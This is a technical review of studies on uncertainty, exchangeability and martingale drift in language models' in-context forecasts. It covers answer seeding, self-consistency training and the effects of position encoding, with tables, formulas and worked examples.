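Jayasekera and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty in Qwen2.5-14B as they gave it more examples of a classification problem. A logistic regression model generated the labels, so the probability of one of the two classes rose or fell smoothly with a number $x$. They tested two values of $x$ within the range of the examples and five outside it. Epistemic uncertainty fell at all seven as the number of examples grew, and fastest at the two within the range. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed fairly stable and was highest at $x=0$, where the two classes overlap most. Bayesian inference would produce the same qualitative pattern.

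Their method does not test the rate, however. They add one extra question to the prompt, average over the model's own answers to it, and measure how much the entropy of the original forecast falls. In an exchangeable model, this fall is a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty. They try several extra questions and keep the one that gives the largest bound.

The bound can be far below the epistemic uncertainty. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior has about 0.0095 nats of epistemic uncertainty about the next toss, but one imagined toss reduces the average entropy by only 0.0002 nats, about a fiftieth as much. The bound also falls faster, roughly as $1/n^2$, while the uncertainty falls as $1/n$. The logistic regression is a different problem, but there too the bound may fall at a different rate from the uncertainty.

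Jayasekera and colleagues also made the forecasts closer to exchangeable by averaging over shuffled orders of the examples and discarding extra questions whose simulated answers shifted the average forecast too much. The decline they found therefore describes the model together with these corrections. When they fitted statistical models to the real and simulated data, as in a martingale posterior, the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depended strongly on the choice of statistical model. $T_3$ avoids this problem for coin flips only because the correct likelihood is known.

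*Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three base models on ordinary language tasks, with up to 240 examples in the prompt. It measured total uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, averaged across different sets of examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the following table shows the percentage of questions on which uncertainty was lower than with four examples, followed by the percentage on which it was higher. The first three tasks have results for 8 and 128 examples, and the three logic tasks have results for 20 and 240.

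| Task | Fewer examples: lower / higher | More examples: lower / higher |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 66.8 / 30.5 | 90.8 / 8.7 |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 71.7 / 20.3 | 92.1 / 5.6 |
| Commonsense questions | 62.2 / 26.2 | 81.2 / 16.6 |
| Ordering three objects | 45.6 / 44.8 | 62.3 / 34.5 |
| Ordering five objects | 58.4 / 33.2 | 83.8 / 13.1 |
| Ordering seven objects | 48.4 / 48.8 | 83.3 / 15.3 |

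Uncertainty fell on most questions once the prompt contained many examples, though on two of the logic tasks the first 20 examples raised it about as often as they lowered it. These increases do not in themselves violate Bayesian updating, because a surprising observation can raise a Bayesian's uncertainty about the parameter, even though a Bayesian expects it to fall on average. For example, if a Bayesian with a uniform prior sees five heads in a row and then a tail, the tail raises the posterior variance from 0.015 to 0.021 and also raises the entropy of the forecast.

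Total uncertainty is also an indirect measure. For a fair coin, it should stay near its maximum of 0.693 nats as examples accumulate, while the epistemic part goes to zero. Wang and colleagues split the total into two parts, but their labels differ from the usual ones. They use "epistemic uncertainty" for the average entropy of the forecast from a single set of examples, which includes ordinary randomness in the answer, and "aleatoric uncertainty" for how much the forecasts disagree when the examples change. Jayasekera and colleagues describe the earlier definitions behind this split as non-standard.

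The average entropy fell as the number of examples grew and accounted for most of the decline in total uncertainty. The disagreement between forecasts from different data sets sometimes grew, for instance when Llama-3.1-8B ordered seven objects and when Qwen-2.5-14B had more than 80 examples. In Qwen-2.5-32B it kept falling. A Bayesian's forecasts from different data sets must eventually agree, but they may first move apart as the data overcome a strong prior. With a Beta(100,100) prior and a fair coin, the variance between the forecasts rises until there are 200 tosses. The growing disagreement in the two smaller models is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not proof of a violation.

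Wang and colleagues also repeated 4 or 10 examples many times, and the copies did not reduce uncertainty the way new examples did. This is sensible, since a copy contains no new information, but a Bayesian who treated every item in the list as an independent draw would count the copies as evidence and become more certain. The result suggests that the language model responds to the variety of its examples as well as their number, which a simple exchangeable model of the list would not predict.

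Uncertainty can also concern a network's weights. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained a six-layer transformer to infer a rule of the form $z=ax+by$ modulo $p$, with hidden $a$ and $b$, from examples in its prompt. They sampled slightly different weights from an approximate posterior and measured how much the resulting networks disagreed. As the number of examples increased from 1 to 32, this disagreement first rose and then fell sharply. The pattern was the same under two different approximations.

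The early rise does not show that the network became less sure of $a$ and $b$. If one version of the network does not know the rule, its forecast spreads over many answers, and the researchers count that spread as aleatoric uncertainty. This aleatoric part fell steadily to a floor, which is the expected direction. It is closer to what a Bayesian reading of in-context learning would call uncertainty about the parameter behind the examples.

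Other recent studies compare only the forecast for the next point. The rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B counts heads and tails but gives older tosses less weight. If these weighted counts are treated as the counts of a Beta distribution, the standard deviation for a fair coin would be about 0.16 after any number of tosses. This figure is inferred from the rule because the researchers measured the model's forecasts but not its uncertainty.

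*BayesBench* illustrates the same gap. It gave 100 coin tosses to each of seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to one half, while those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. A forecast shows only where a belief is centred, so an extreme one does not establish overconfidence. For this reason, *BayesBench* reports only the error in the mean.

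Awada (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, compared the models' forecasts with those of a Bayesian predictor and a plug-in predictor, which estimates the parameter and predicts as if the estimate were exact. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially with little data, and the difference vanished as the two predictors converged. This is evidence that the models hedge their early forecasts, but not about how much uncertainty they have left, because a plug-in predictor has no epistemic uncertainty if it keeps its estimate fixed and about as much as a Bayesian predictor if it updates the estimate after each sampled observation, as in the Bayesian bootstrap.

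Experimenters who control the training data can make a more direct comparison. Ye and Namkoong trained small transformers on exchangeable sequences, generated many continuations, and compared the distribution of the resulting parameter estimates with the exact posterior. Enforcing exchangeability through the attention mask, which sets the earlier points each prediction can use, brought the two distributions much closer, even in a model with 41 times fewer parameters. Their measure covers the whole posterior, so a model with the right rate of decline but no parameter uncertainty would score badly.

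## Belief drift when a model answers the same question repeatedly

Kim and colleagues tested models with multiple-choice questions instead of coin tosses or invented patient records, which are unusual inputs for a language model. They had models answer the same question many times in a row and tracked the probability of each option as the list of answers grew.

### One question, a hundred answers

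Kim and colleagues call the procedure prompted predictive resampling. The prompt contains an instruction and a question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction is to assign a probability to each option and then write 100 answers sampled from those probabilities, one letter per line. The model predicts each letter from the preceding text, including the letters it has already written.

There are only four or five possible answer letters, so the researchers can read the probability of every option at every position. This removes much of the sampling noise that limited the 2024 tests.

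In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They measured drift on 50 questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), AI2-ARC (school science) and TinyMMLU (100 questions taken from a broad set of exams). They excluded questions on which more than half of the lists broke the required format.

### The drift measure

Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ be the answers so far and $Q$ the prompt. The forecast for the answer $k$ places ahead is

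$$p_n^{(k)}(a)=p(Z_{n+k}=a\mid Z_{1:n},Q).$$

With $k=1$ this is the next-answer forecast, which the model supplies directly. For larger $k$, the researchers generate the answers in between many times and average the forecasts at the end. The martingale property requires $p_n^{(k)}=p_n^{(1)}$ for every history, so they use the distance between the two as a measure of violation:

$$\overline{\mathrm{EMD}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Z_{1:n}}\Big[d\big(p_n^{(k)},\,p_n^{(1)}\big)\Big].$$

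Here $K$ is the number of horizons and EMD stands for expected martingale drift. The distance $d$ between two forecasts is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each option. If the next-answer forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the forecast for ten answers ahead is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the distance is 0.2. A second version fixes $k=10$ and starts after the first $b$ answers, to show how quickly the drift fades.

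Unlike $T_1$, this measure cannot be negative, so random errors do not cancel. For example, if a question has two options and the model's forecasts at some later position have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 32 paths, even an exact martingale would score about 0.06. Kim and colleagues do not report what an exact martingale would score in their tests. The random error is larger when forecasts respond more strongly to earlier answers, so an intervention that weakens this response lowers the measured drift even if the average forecast changes as much as before.

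The researchers also select the histories they test, drawing one of the five most likely for each length (0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 answers). If a model gives independent answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the five most likely histories of eight answers together have a probability of about 5 per cent. Each contains the most likely answer at least seven times, compared with about five times in a typical history. The measure therefore provides little evidence about what happens after a mixed history, where a model's handling of disagreement among its own answers would matter most.

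### Early drift and later stability

On a CommonsenseQA question, Llama-3.1-8B's average forecast shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift measure followed the same pattern for both models. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale violation is largely transient in this setting. They give the size of the drift only in charts.

This is compatible with the coin results because the two studies are sensitive to different kinds of drift. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 over the first five of 100 answers would change $T_1$ by only about 0.006, less than one standard error with 200 paths. A steady rise of 0.00036 per answer is just large enough for $T_1$ to detect on 100-answer paths, but it moves the forecast by less than 0.004 over ten answers, which is too little for the distance measure to separate from noise. The answer lists could therefore also contain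 the slow drift that Falck and colleagues saw over a thousand tosses.

Kim and colleagues caution that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. For example, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.5 at first, then 0.3 whenever the previous answer was A and 0.7 whenever it was not. As with the coin forecaster used earlier to explain $T_2$, the average is the same in every position, here 0.5, but the martingale property fails because, after an answer of A, the forecast is 0.3 for the next answer and 0.58 for the one after that.

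The drift measure would detect the alternating model because it compares forecasts from the same history. At $k=10$, the alternating model would score 0.4 after any history of at least one answer. The fall in measured drift is therefore better evidence than the flat average, though noise and the choice of histories limit what it can show.

Kim and colleagues compare the early phase to the burn-in of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method in which users discard the first draws because they still depend on the starting point. The comparison supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because after burn-in every run of such a chain has the same long-run frequencies. The alternating model is a chain of this type, since half of its answers are A on every path. In a martingale posterior, different paths settle at different values, and that variation represents the uncertainty. A flat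 average forecast is compatible with either kind of model, so telling the two apart would require comparing the share of each answer across long paths.

### Why the first answers differ

Kim and colleagues' intuition is that a feedback loop explains this pattern, though they do not claim to know the mechanism. If a model's forecast is concentrated on one option, its list of answers repeats that option, and if several options are plausible, the list is mixed. The list therefore summarizes the model's own uncertainty. On this account, the forecast is unsteady at first because the list is too short to summarize that uncertainty well, and it settles once the list is long enough.

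Feedback of this kind can explain why individual forecasts move less as the list grows, but not why their average moves. The uniform-prior forecaster of the coin also responds to every toss it generates, yet its average forecast stays the same. The average drifts only if the first forecast differs systematically from later ones.

Experiments on random numbers suggest a reason for this drift. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for lists of 1,024 values from a distribution named in the prompt. Over repeated runs, the first and second values did not follow that distribution, and lists of Gaussian draws always began within a very small range. The models did not have to infer the distribution, yet the start of the list still differed from the rest.

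Instruction tuning may contribute to this drift. Asked to choose a digit from 0 to 9 at random, the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 per cent, while the base version gave no digit more than 14 per cent. With all its earlier choices in context, Gemini-2.5-Pro tended to move away from recent ones, and choices up to about ten places apart were negatively correlated. If a model starts with a strong favourite and then avoids repeating itself, its average answer will shift early and then become steadier.

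*B-score* provides a more direct comparison, although its authors did not design it as a martingale test. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight models each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in one conversation, where the earlier answers stayed visible. The first turn of the long conversation is the same request as a separate one. If the martingale property held, each option would therefore have the same average share in both conditions. The results for GPT-4o were:

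| Type of question | Share of the top answer, separate conversations | Share of the same answer, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Personal preference | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard factual question | 0.68 | 0.39 |

On easy factual questions the share hardly changed. Selecting the most common answer from the separate conversations inflates the first column slightly, but with 30 answers per condition this cannot explain a fall from 0.77 to 0.29. Vo and colleagues interpret the change as the model correcting its own bias, which is a fair description for random choices. The change is still a large violation of the martingale property, and it occurs without any instruction to write a list.

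The feedback explanation also fits the fall on hard questions, since the model may have had several candidate answers from the start. The random-choice questions are harder to explain this way, because their wording makes the correct forecast obvious. At least part of the early drift therefore seems to come from how models start and balance lists, whatever information they have about the question.

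A balanced list isn't a reliable sample either. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B makes large errors when it draws separately from simple distributions, and that neighbouring values in its lists are strongly correlated. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When the models produced 1,000 values in one list, the median model matched 7 per cent of the distributions. When the values came from separate requests, ten of the 11 models matched none. They describe long lists as being corrected early on, while errors accumulate later. They also report that accuracy got worse as the number of samples rose, so answers that are stable over 100 repetitions may not stay stable over 1,000.

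### Answer seeding

Kim and colleagues propose two ways to shorten the unstable phase. The simpler one, answer seeding, needs no training. The researchers ask the question on its own, requesting only one letter, and collect one or five independent answers. They place these answers in the prompt after the question as seeds, and the model continues the list from there. Each path gets fresh seeds, and the final estimate averages over them.

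Seeding reduced the drift in both models. It also had a large effect on accuracy, which Kim and colleagues calculate from the average share of each option in a long list. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the leading option was correct:

| Model and benchmark | No seeds | One seed | Five seeds | Direct query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 50.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
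| Llama-3.1-8B, AI2-ARC | 62.6 | 77.8 | 80.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TinyMMLU | 46.0 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 72.2 | 75.2 | not reported |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the list settles on the model's true belief. Without seeds, Llama-3.1-8B's settled belief is right on half of the CommonsenseQA questions, while the model gets 78 per cent right when asked directly. Either the long instruction makes the first forecast worse, or the early drift leads the list away from a good first forecast. Kim and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the first forecast under the list instruction, which would show which explanation is correct.

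They also argue that seeding leaves the average final belief unchanged. With $I$ for the instruction, $S$ for the seeds and $\theta_\infty$ for the limit of the forecasts, their equation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\mathbb{E}[\theta_\infty\mid I,Q,S]\big]=\mathbb{E}[\theta_\infty\mid I,Q].$$

The law of total expectation guarantees this equation if the seeds have the same distribution as the first answers the model would write under the list instruction. But the seeds come from a different prompt, the direct query. If the equation held in practice, the leading option would be the same with and without seeds, apart from sampling error. The gap on CommonsenseQA is 28 percentage points, which is roughly six standard errors with about 200 questions.

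A simpler explanation for low drift after seeding is that the model may be copying answers already in the list, which begins with seeds from the direct query. A forecaster that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the list so far, as in the Bayesian bootstrap, would on average match the direct-query distribution at every position. It would therefore have no drift and the same accuracy as the direct query. Llama-3.1-8B with five seeds comes within 0.2 points of the direct query's accuracy on all three benchmarks.

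### Training early forecasts to match later ones

The other remedy changes the model's weights. Kim and colleagues fine-tune the model with a self-consistency loss, which compares the forecasts for two positions $k_1<k_2$ from the same history:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SC}}=\mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\Big[-\sum_a \hat p_n^{(k_2)}(a)\,\ln \hat p_n^{(k_1)}(a)\Big].$$

The hats mark averages over simulated continuations. The optimiser treats the later forecast as a fixed target and adjusts the weights to bring the earlier forecast closer to it. This is meant to give the first answer the probabilities that the model would otherwise reach only after several answers. Training used only 20 groups of answer lists for Llama-3.1-8B and 12 for OLMo-3-7B, all from CommonsenseQA.

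Training reduced drift in both models on all three benchmarks, including the two not used for training, and combining training with seeding gave the lowest drift. This is good evidence that the models learned a general tendency to keep their forecasts steady. However, the loss does not reward correct answers. A model that gives option A a probability of 1 on every question would have no drift, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true.

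Their accuracy tables also omit trained models without seeds, even though training is supposed to make seeds unnecessary. The trained models appear only with one or five seeds. Without seeds, the later forecasts in a list are the inaccurate ones, so training towards them could make the first answer worse. With seeds, the trained Llama-3.1-8B answered 77 to 78 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions correctly.

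### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and colleagues support the loss with a theorem about a single fixed question. For any functions $f$ and $h$ with values between −1 and 1, it bounds the quantity that Falck and colleagues used to construct their checks, which is zero under the martingale property:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[h(Z_{1:n})\,\big(f(Z_{n+k})-f(Z_{n+1})\big)\big]\Big|\le C\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

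The theorem has three assumptions:

- The simulated averages converge to the model's true forecasts as the number of continuations grows, uniformly over histories and horizons.
- After training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts at any two horizons is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the history.
- The training loss includes every pair of horizons with positive probability.

The theorem's assumption about the divergence is already close to its conclusion. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to turn a small divergence into a small difference in probabilities, which gives $C=\sqrt{2}$. In the earlier example, where the probability of heads is 0.308 at one toss and 0.336 at the next, the divergence is 0.0018. This gives a bound of 0.060, close to the true maximum of 0.056. The theorem does not show whether training achieves a small $\varepsilon$ after every history, which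 has to be tested empirically.

In training, $k_2$ was never larger than 6, and the histories contained at most eight answers for Llama-3.1-8B and two for OLMo-3-7B. Small permitted changes can add up beyond that range. A forecast that may change by 0.028 between horizons 1 and 6 may change by as much as 0.56 over 100 answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that the instability occurs only at the start of the list. The theorem does not support this claim, though their measurements do for the lists they generated.

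A second theorem extends the result to new questions by replacing $\varepsilon$ with the training loss. This makes the bound much weaker, because a cross-entropy loss can't fall below the entropy of the target, which is usually above zero. For a two-option forecast of 0.308, the entropy is 0.617 nats. With the horizons drawn as in training, the bound becomes $\sqrt{50\times 0.617}$, or about 5.6, although the difference it limits can never exceed 2. A useful bound would have to use only the part of the loss above the entropy.

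Kim and colleagues relate their theorem to *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, which studies sequences that are almost conditionally identically distributed. In such a sequence, the forecasts for the next two points may differ by up to $\xi_n$ after $n$ points. If the expected sum of the $\xi_n$ is finite, the forecasts converge and the sequence becomes exchangeable in the limit. A fixed bound such as $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ does not meet this condition because its sum over all steps is infinite. For example, a model that gives A a probability of 0.49 after an A and 0.51 otherwise has an expected drift of at most about 0.01 per step, but its forecast never settles.

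A finite total drift ensures only that the forecasts converge, and they may converge far from the first one. The forecaster from the coin experiments that writes a 1 on 5 per cent of tosses drifts steadily upwards and converges to certainty of heads. Its total drift is still finite, because a probability can't rise above 1.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the answers given with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent are correct. Expected calibration error sorts forecasts by confidence into bins, 15 in this case, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score is the squared distance from a forecast that gives the correct option a probability of 1. Lower values are better for all three. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA:

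| | Calibration error | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seeds | 0.127 | 1.518 | 0.643 |
| One seed | 0.152 | 0.911 | 0.384 |
| Five seeds | 0.197 | 0.883 | 0.432 |
| Trained, one seed | 0.114 | 0.972 | 0.354 |
| Trained, five seeds | 0.067 | 0.789 | 0.330 |
| Direct query | 0.107 | 3.036 | 0.345 |

Seeding reduced the drift but raised the calibration error, and with five seeds the error was almost twice that of the direct query. The trained model with five seeds did best on all three measures. Its gain over the direct query is largest in log loss. The direct query is right on 78 per cent of questions, but its log loss is worse than the 1.609 of a uniform guess over five options. This happens when a model gives the correct option a probability near zero on the questions it gets wrong. Any method that makes forecasts less extreme would help reduce this loss. A comparison with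 raising the model's temperature would show how much of the gain requires coherence.

Results for other models are mixed. For OLMo-3-7B on TinyMMLU, the calibration error was lowest without seeds or training, at 0.094, and reached 0.299 with both training and five seeds. For OLMo-3.1-32B on CommonsenseQA, it fell steadily from 0.281 without seeds to 0.113 with five. For OLMo-3-7B on CommonsenseQA, the log loss and Brier score without seeds each match their five-seed values to four decimal places, even though accuracy differs by more than 15 points, so at least one pair of entries is probably wrong.

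In a summary for lay readers, Kim and colleagues call the improvement in calibration drastic, but in the paper they acknowledge that enforcing the martingale property does not improve calibration steadily.

There is no theoretical reason to expect a model that satisfies the martingale property to be well calibrated. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) finds that even mild mismatches between the forecasting rule and the data can leave a martingale posterior poorly calibrated. Conversely, Matta, Naphade and Zou find in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that widely used confidence estimates can look well calibrated while breaking the rules of coherent probability.

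### What repeated answers measure

A model's earlier answers to a question give it no new information about the question, because it wrote them all itself. The experiment therefore tests whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, and provides little evidence about how it learns from examples.

It is also unclear what a coherent list of answers should look like. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4 could keep answering independently, repeat its first answer because the question has only one correct answer, or become somewhat more likely to repeat each answer it gives. All three lists can be exchangeable and free of drift, but they imply different amounts of epistemic uncertainty, just as forecasters who give the same probability for the next coin toss can differ in how certain they are about the coin's bias.

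The prompts ask for independent answers and tell the models not to take their earlier answers into account. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have no drift, but its martingale posterior would be a single point. Any spread between paths would come from failing to follow the instruction, which makes it a doubtful measure of what the model doesn't know. The prompt for OLMo also forbids repeating patterns such as ABAB, which independent answers would sometimes produce. A model has to take its earlier answers into account to avoid these patterns.

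Kim and colleagues extended the experiment to written reasoning with OLMo-3.1-32B. The model wrote a series of solutions to the same problem, taken from either GSM8K (school mathematics) or GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers converted each solution into a vector of the model's internal activations, averaged the vectors at each position in the series over many runs, and compared averages five positions apart. On 50 questions from each set, the similarity between these averages rose as the series grew, and it rose faster when the prompt already contained independently written solutions.

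The result resembles the one for single letters, but the measure is less precise. It compares averages over all runs, so it cannot detect the kind of violation that the alternating model shows. The vectors may also reflect changes in length or wording as well as in the answer. Unlike a single letter, the first written solution may include a calculation that the model had not done before. Later forecasts can use that calculation, so a change in the average forecast may be an improvement.

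## Where the violations come from

The architecture of a general-purpose language model does not enforce the martingale property, so a model has it only to the extent that it learns it in training. Possible causes of violations include the encoding of each token's position, errors that accumulate over a long path, instruction tuning, and training data that are rarely exchangeable.

Most experiments on these causes measure order sensitivity rather than belief drift, but either can occur without the other. Consider the coin forecaster that outputs a 1 on 5 per cent of tosses and otherwise outputs a 1 with probability equal to the share of ones so far. Its forecast depends only on the counts, so reordering the tosses has no effect, yet the forecast drifts upward as it generates more tosses. The constant-weight rule is sensitive to order but has no drift. Making a model less sensitive to order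 may therefore leave its drift unchanged.

### Position encoding

Transformers use attention to combine information from different tokens. Attention by itself does not depend on the order of the tokens. Because order matters in prose, designers add a position encoding, a signal that varies with a token's place in the sequence. In a list of coin tosses, this signal carries no information about the coin, but the model's predictions may still depend on it.

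Awada tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by changing the position numbers while keeping the weights and text fixed. In one condition, the numbering restarted at each example, so the numbers showed the order of tokens inside an example but not the example's place in the list. In another, a random offset was added to each example's position numbers. The test used 64 lists of 16 examples, each in 16 orders. The control was a task in which the first example has a special meaning, so order matters.

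| Task | Position numbers | Variance across orders | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable examples | Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 |
| Exchangeable examples | Restarted at each example | 0.00024 | 0.636 |
| Exchangeable examples | Random offsets | 0.0053 | 0.683 |
| First example special | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| First example special | Restarted at each example | 0.0105 | 0.660 |
| First example special | Random offsets | 0.0202 | 0.379 |

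Restarting the numbers cut the variance due to order about 21-fold on exchangeable examples and raised the log loss by only 0.020. If these are variances of a probability, the standard deviation fell from about 7 percentage points to 1.6. The original variance in the model's forecasts was large, at two fifths of the posterior variance (0.013) of a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and sees 8 heads in 16 tosses.

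Part of the reduction may come from a weaker response to the examples, since a model that ignored them would not be sensitive to their order. The log loss suggests that this is not the whole explanation. If the task has two possible answers, always forecasting one half gives a log loss of 0.693, and the model's was lower. In the control, the model lost most of its accuracy where the first example mattered, so restarting the numbers is not a general remedy.

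Awada also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses, with four types of position encoding and with none. The variance across orderings was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ with an encoding and about $3.7\times10^{-16}$ without one. Awada concludes that the encoding, not the architecture, causes the failure of exchangeability.

Without an encoding, the forecast is insensitive to order by construction, because these networks pool the information from all tosses in a way that depends only on which tosses are in the list. The standard deviation of about $2\times10^{-8}$ is the size of a rounding error in single-precision arithmetic. The experiment confirms that the network works as designed, but it cannot show that a language model would become insensitive to order if it lost its position encoding.

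Language models normally use causal attention, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. This gives the network information about position even without positional encodings. Suppose a network has two layers, and in each layer every token takes the average of itself and all earlier tokens. For the tosses 1, 0, the first layer produces 1 and 0.5, and the last value in the second layer is 0.75. For 0, 1, the first layer produces 0 and 0.5, and the last value is 0.25. With 50 tosses, the first toss has a weight of 0.09 in the final value and the last has a weight of 0.0004, while a plain average would give each 0.02. The architecture allows this imbalance, though training can counteract it. Causal attention may also account for the order sensitivity that remained in Qwen2.5-7B after the numbers restarted.

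Comparing the two experiments further weakens the argument that position encoding causes the violations. The small networks with an encoding had a variance of at most about $10^{-6}$, about 5,000 times less than Qwen2.5-7B with normal numbering. The tasks and list lengths differ, but not enough to make such a gap unimportant. An encoding makes order sensitivity possible, but the amount seems to depend mostly on what the network has learned, and the small networks had trained only on lists in which order was irrelevant.

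An earlier version of Awada's paper, from July 2025, claimed that position encoding causes martingale violations of order $(\log n)/n$. Violations of that size in the covariance between tosses would eventually exceed the epistemic variance, which falls as $1/n$. The theorems in the current version, from June 2026, do not include this claim. An appendix analyses a simplified model in which the standard deviation across orders is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{n-1}$, provided that the network's sensitivity to position stays bounded. This is an upper limit on order sensitivity, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier rate for drift. The measurements cover lists of 16, 20 and 40 points, too narrow a range to establish a rate.

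### Drift without order sensitivity

Awada's figures suggest that even the network without position encoding violates the martingale property. For sequences of 200 tosses, Awada measured how much each network's total log loss exceeded that of a Bayesian with a Beta(1/2,1/2) prior. An exchangeable network would have the same total loss for every order of the same tosses. Across the five types of network, the excess was 0.0017 to 0.0022 bits per toss when averaged over orders, but 0.0049 to 0.0098 in the worst order.

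Suppose that these ranges include the network without an encoding and that the worst order is the worst for a given set of tosses. The gap is then at least 0.0027 bits per toss, or 0.54 bits over the sequence, so the network gives a typical order at least 1.4 times the probability of the worst one. Such a network is not exchangeable, even though its forecasts ignore the order of past tosses. A coin forecaster that ignores the order of past tosses and has the martingale property must be exchangeable, so this network cannot have the property.

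A small model that Ye and Namkoong analyse shows how this can happen. It is a transformer with one attention layer, applied to linear regression. Each data point pairs an input $x$ with an answer $y=wx+\text{noise}$, where the slope $w$ is hidden. With a single input variable, the network's average prediction for a new $x$ after $t$ points is

$$\hat y=\frac{\gamma\,x}{t+1}\sum_{i=1}^{t}x_i y_i ,$$

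where $\gamma$ is a number that training adjusts. The sum is the same in every order, and Ye and Namkoong conclude that the model is infinitely exchangeable for any fixed value of $\gamma$. But the theorem of Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini also requires symmetry between the next two points, which depends on $\gamma$.

Suppose that the inputs have a standard normal distribution and that the network generates the next answer itself. The expected value of the new product $xy$ is then the network's current slope, and a short calculation shows that the average slope changes by a factor of

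$$\frac{t+1+\gamma}{t+2}.$$

This equals 1 only if $\gamma=1$. With a smaller value, the predicted slope shrinks towards zero along the network's own paths.

Training on short sequences gives a smaller $\gamma$. If the hidden slope and the noise both have standard normal distributions, the average squared error over sequences of 8 points is lowest at $\gamma=0.69$. With that value, when a network has seen 8 points and generates 24 more, its predicted slope shrinks by about a third on average. For training sequences of 128 points, the best value is 0.94, and the predicted slope shrinks by about 7 per cent over the same 24 generated points.

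A Bayesian estimate also shrinks the slope towards zero when there are few data points, but the shrinkage fades as points accumulate. This network has only one adjustable number, shared across all lengths, so its shrinkage is a compromise between them and its predictions drift, even with perfect training and no information about order. Real language models are far more flexible, so the size of the effect does not carry over to them. The example shows that limited capacity and short training sequences are enough to cause drift.

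Some networks designed for tabular data would allow a direct test because they ignore the order of the observed points by design. One is TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues pretrained on synthetic tables, following the transformer approach of Müller and colleagues. Ye and Namkoong cite its competitive predictions on real data sets longer than those it was trained on. Good predictions do not establish the martingale property, but any drift in such a network would have to come from something other than order sensitivity.

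### Lapses on long paths

If a model has a small probability $p$ of a lapse at each point, the probability of at least one lapse over a path of $m$ points is $1-(1-p)^m$. Falck and colleagues sketch an explanation in which a lapse can occur when the model updates its belief about whether its task is, for example, learning from a list or taking part in a dialogue.

A lapse changes the average forecast along the path only if its effects last. If a model writes one stray toss and then continues as before, every position has the same chance of a stray toss, so the average hardly changes. But suppose a lapse starts a run of ones that continues to the end of the path. If the chance of a lapse at each toss is $p=0.001$ and the forecast is 0.3 before any lapse, the average forecast after $i$ tosses is $1-0.7\times0.999^i$. The following table shows the results for 200 paths, before outlying paths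 are removed.

| Generated tosses | Paths with a lapse | Average forecast at the end | Expected $T_1$ | Standard error without lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.317 | −0.009 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.367 | −0.033 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 0.743 | −0.217 | 0.002 |

A lapse rate of one in a thousand would usually go unnoticed on the short paths and be obvious on the longest. Falck and colleagues found the same general pattern in the language models. However, a slight upward bias on every toss also produces that pattern, so it doesn't show that lapses are the cause.

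The formula also does not explain the direction of the drift. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generated more and more ones whether the true bias was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Lapses into unrelated behaviour could just as well have produced runs of zeros or shifted every forecast towards one half, so the explanation works only if the lapses favour ones.

Awada's measurements of Qwen2.5-7B give some idea of how often a newer model leaves the format. In a list of coin tosses, the probability that the model assigned to anything other than the two permitted symbols was 9.3 per cent after 4 tosses, 1.4 per cent after 16, 0.2 per cent after 64 and 0.04 per cent after 256. If it fell smoothly between 64 and 256 tosses, a path covering that range would have roughly a 15 per cent chance of leaving the format at least once, compared with 32 per cent at a constant rate of 0.2 per cent.

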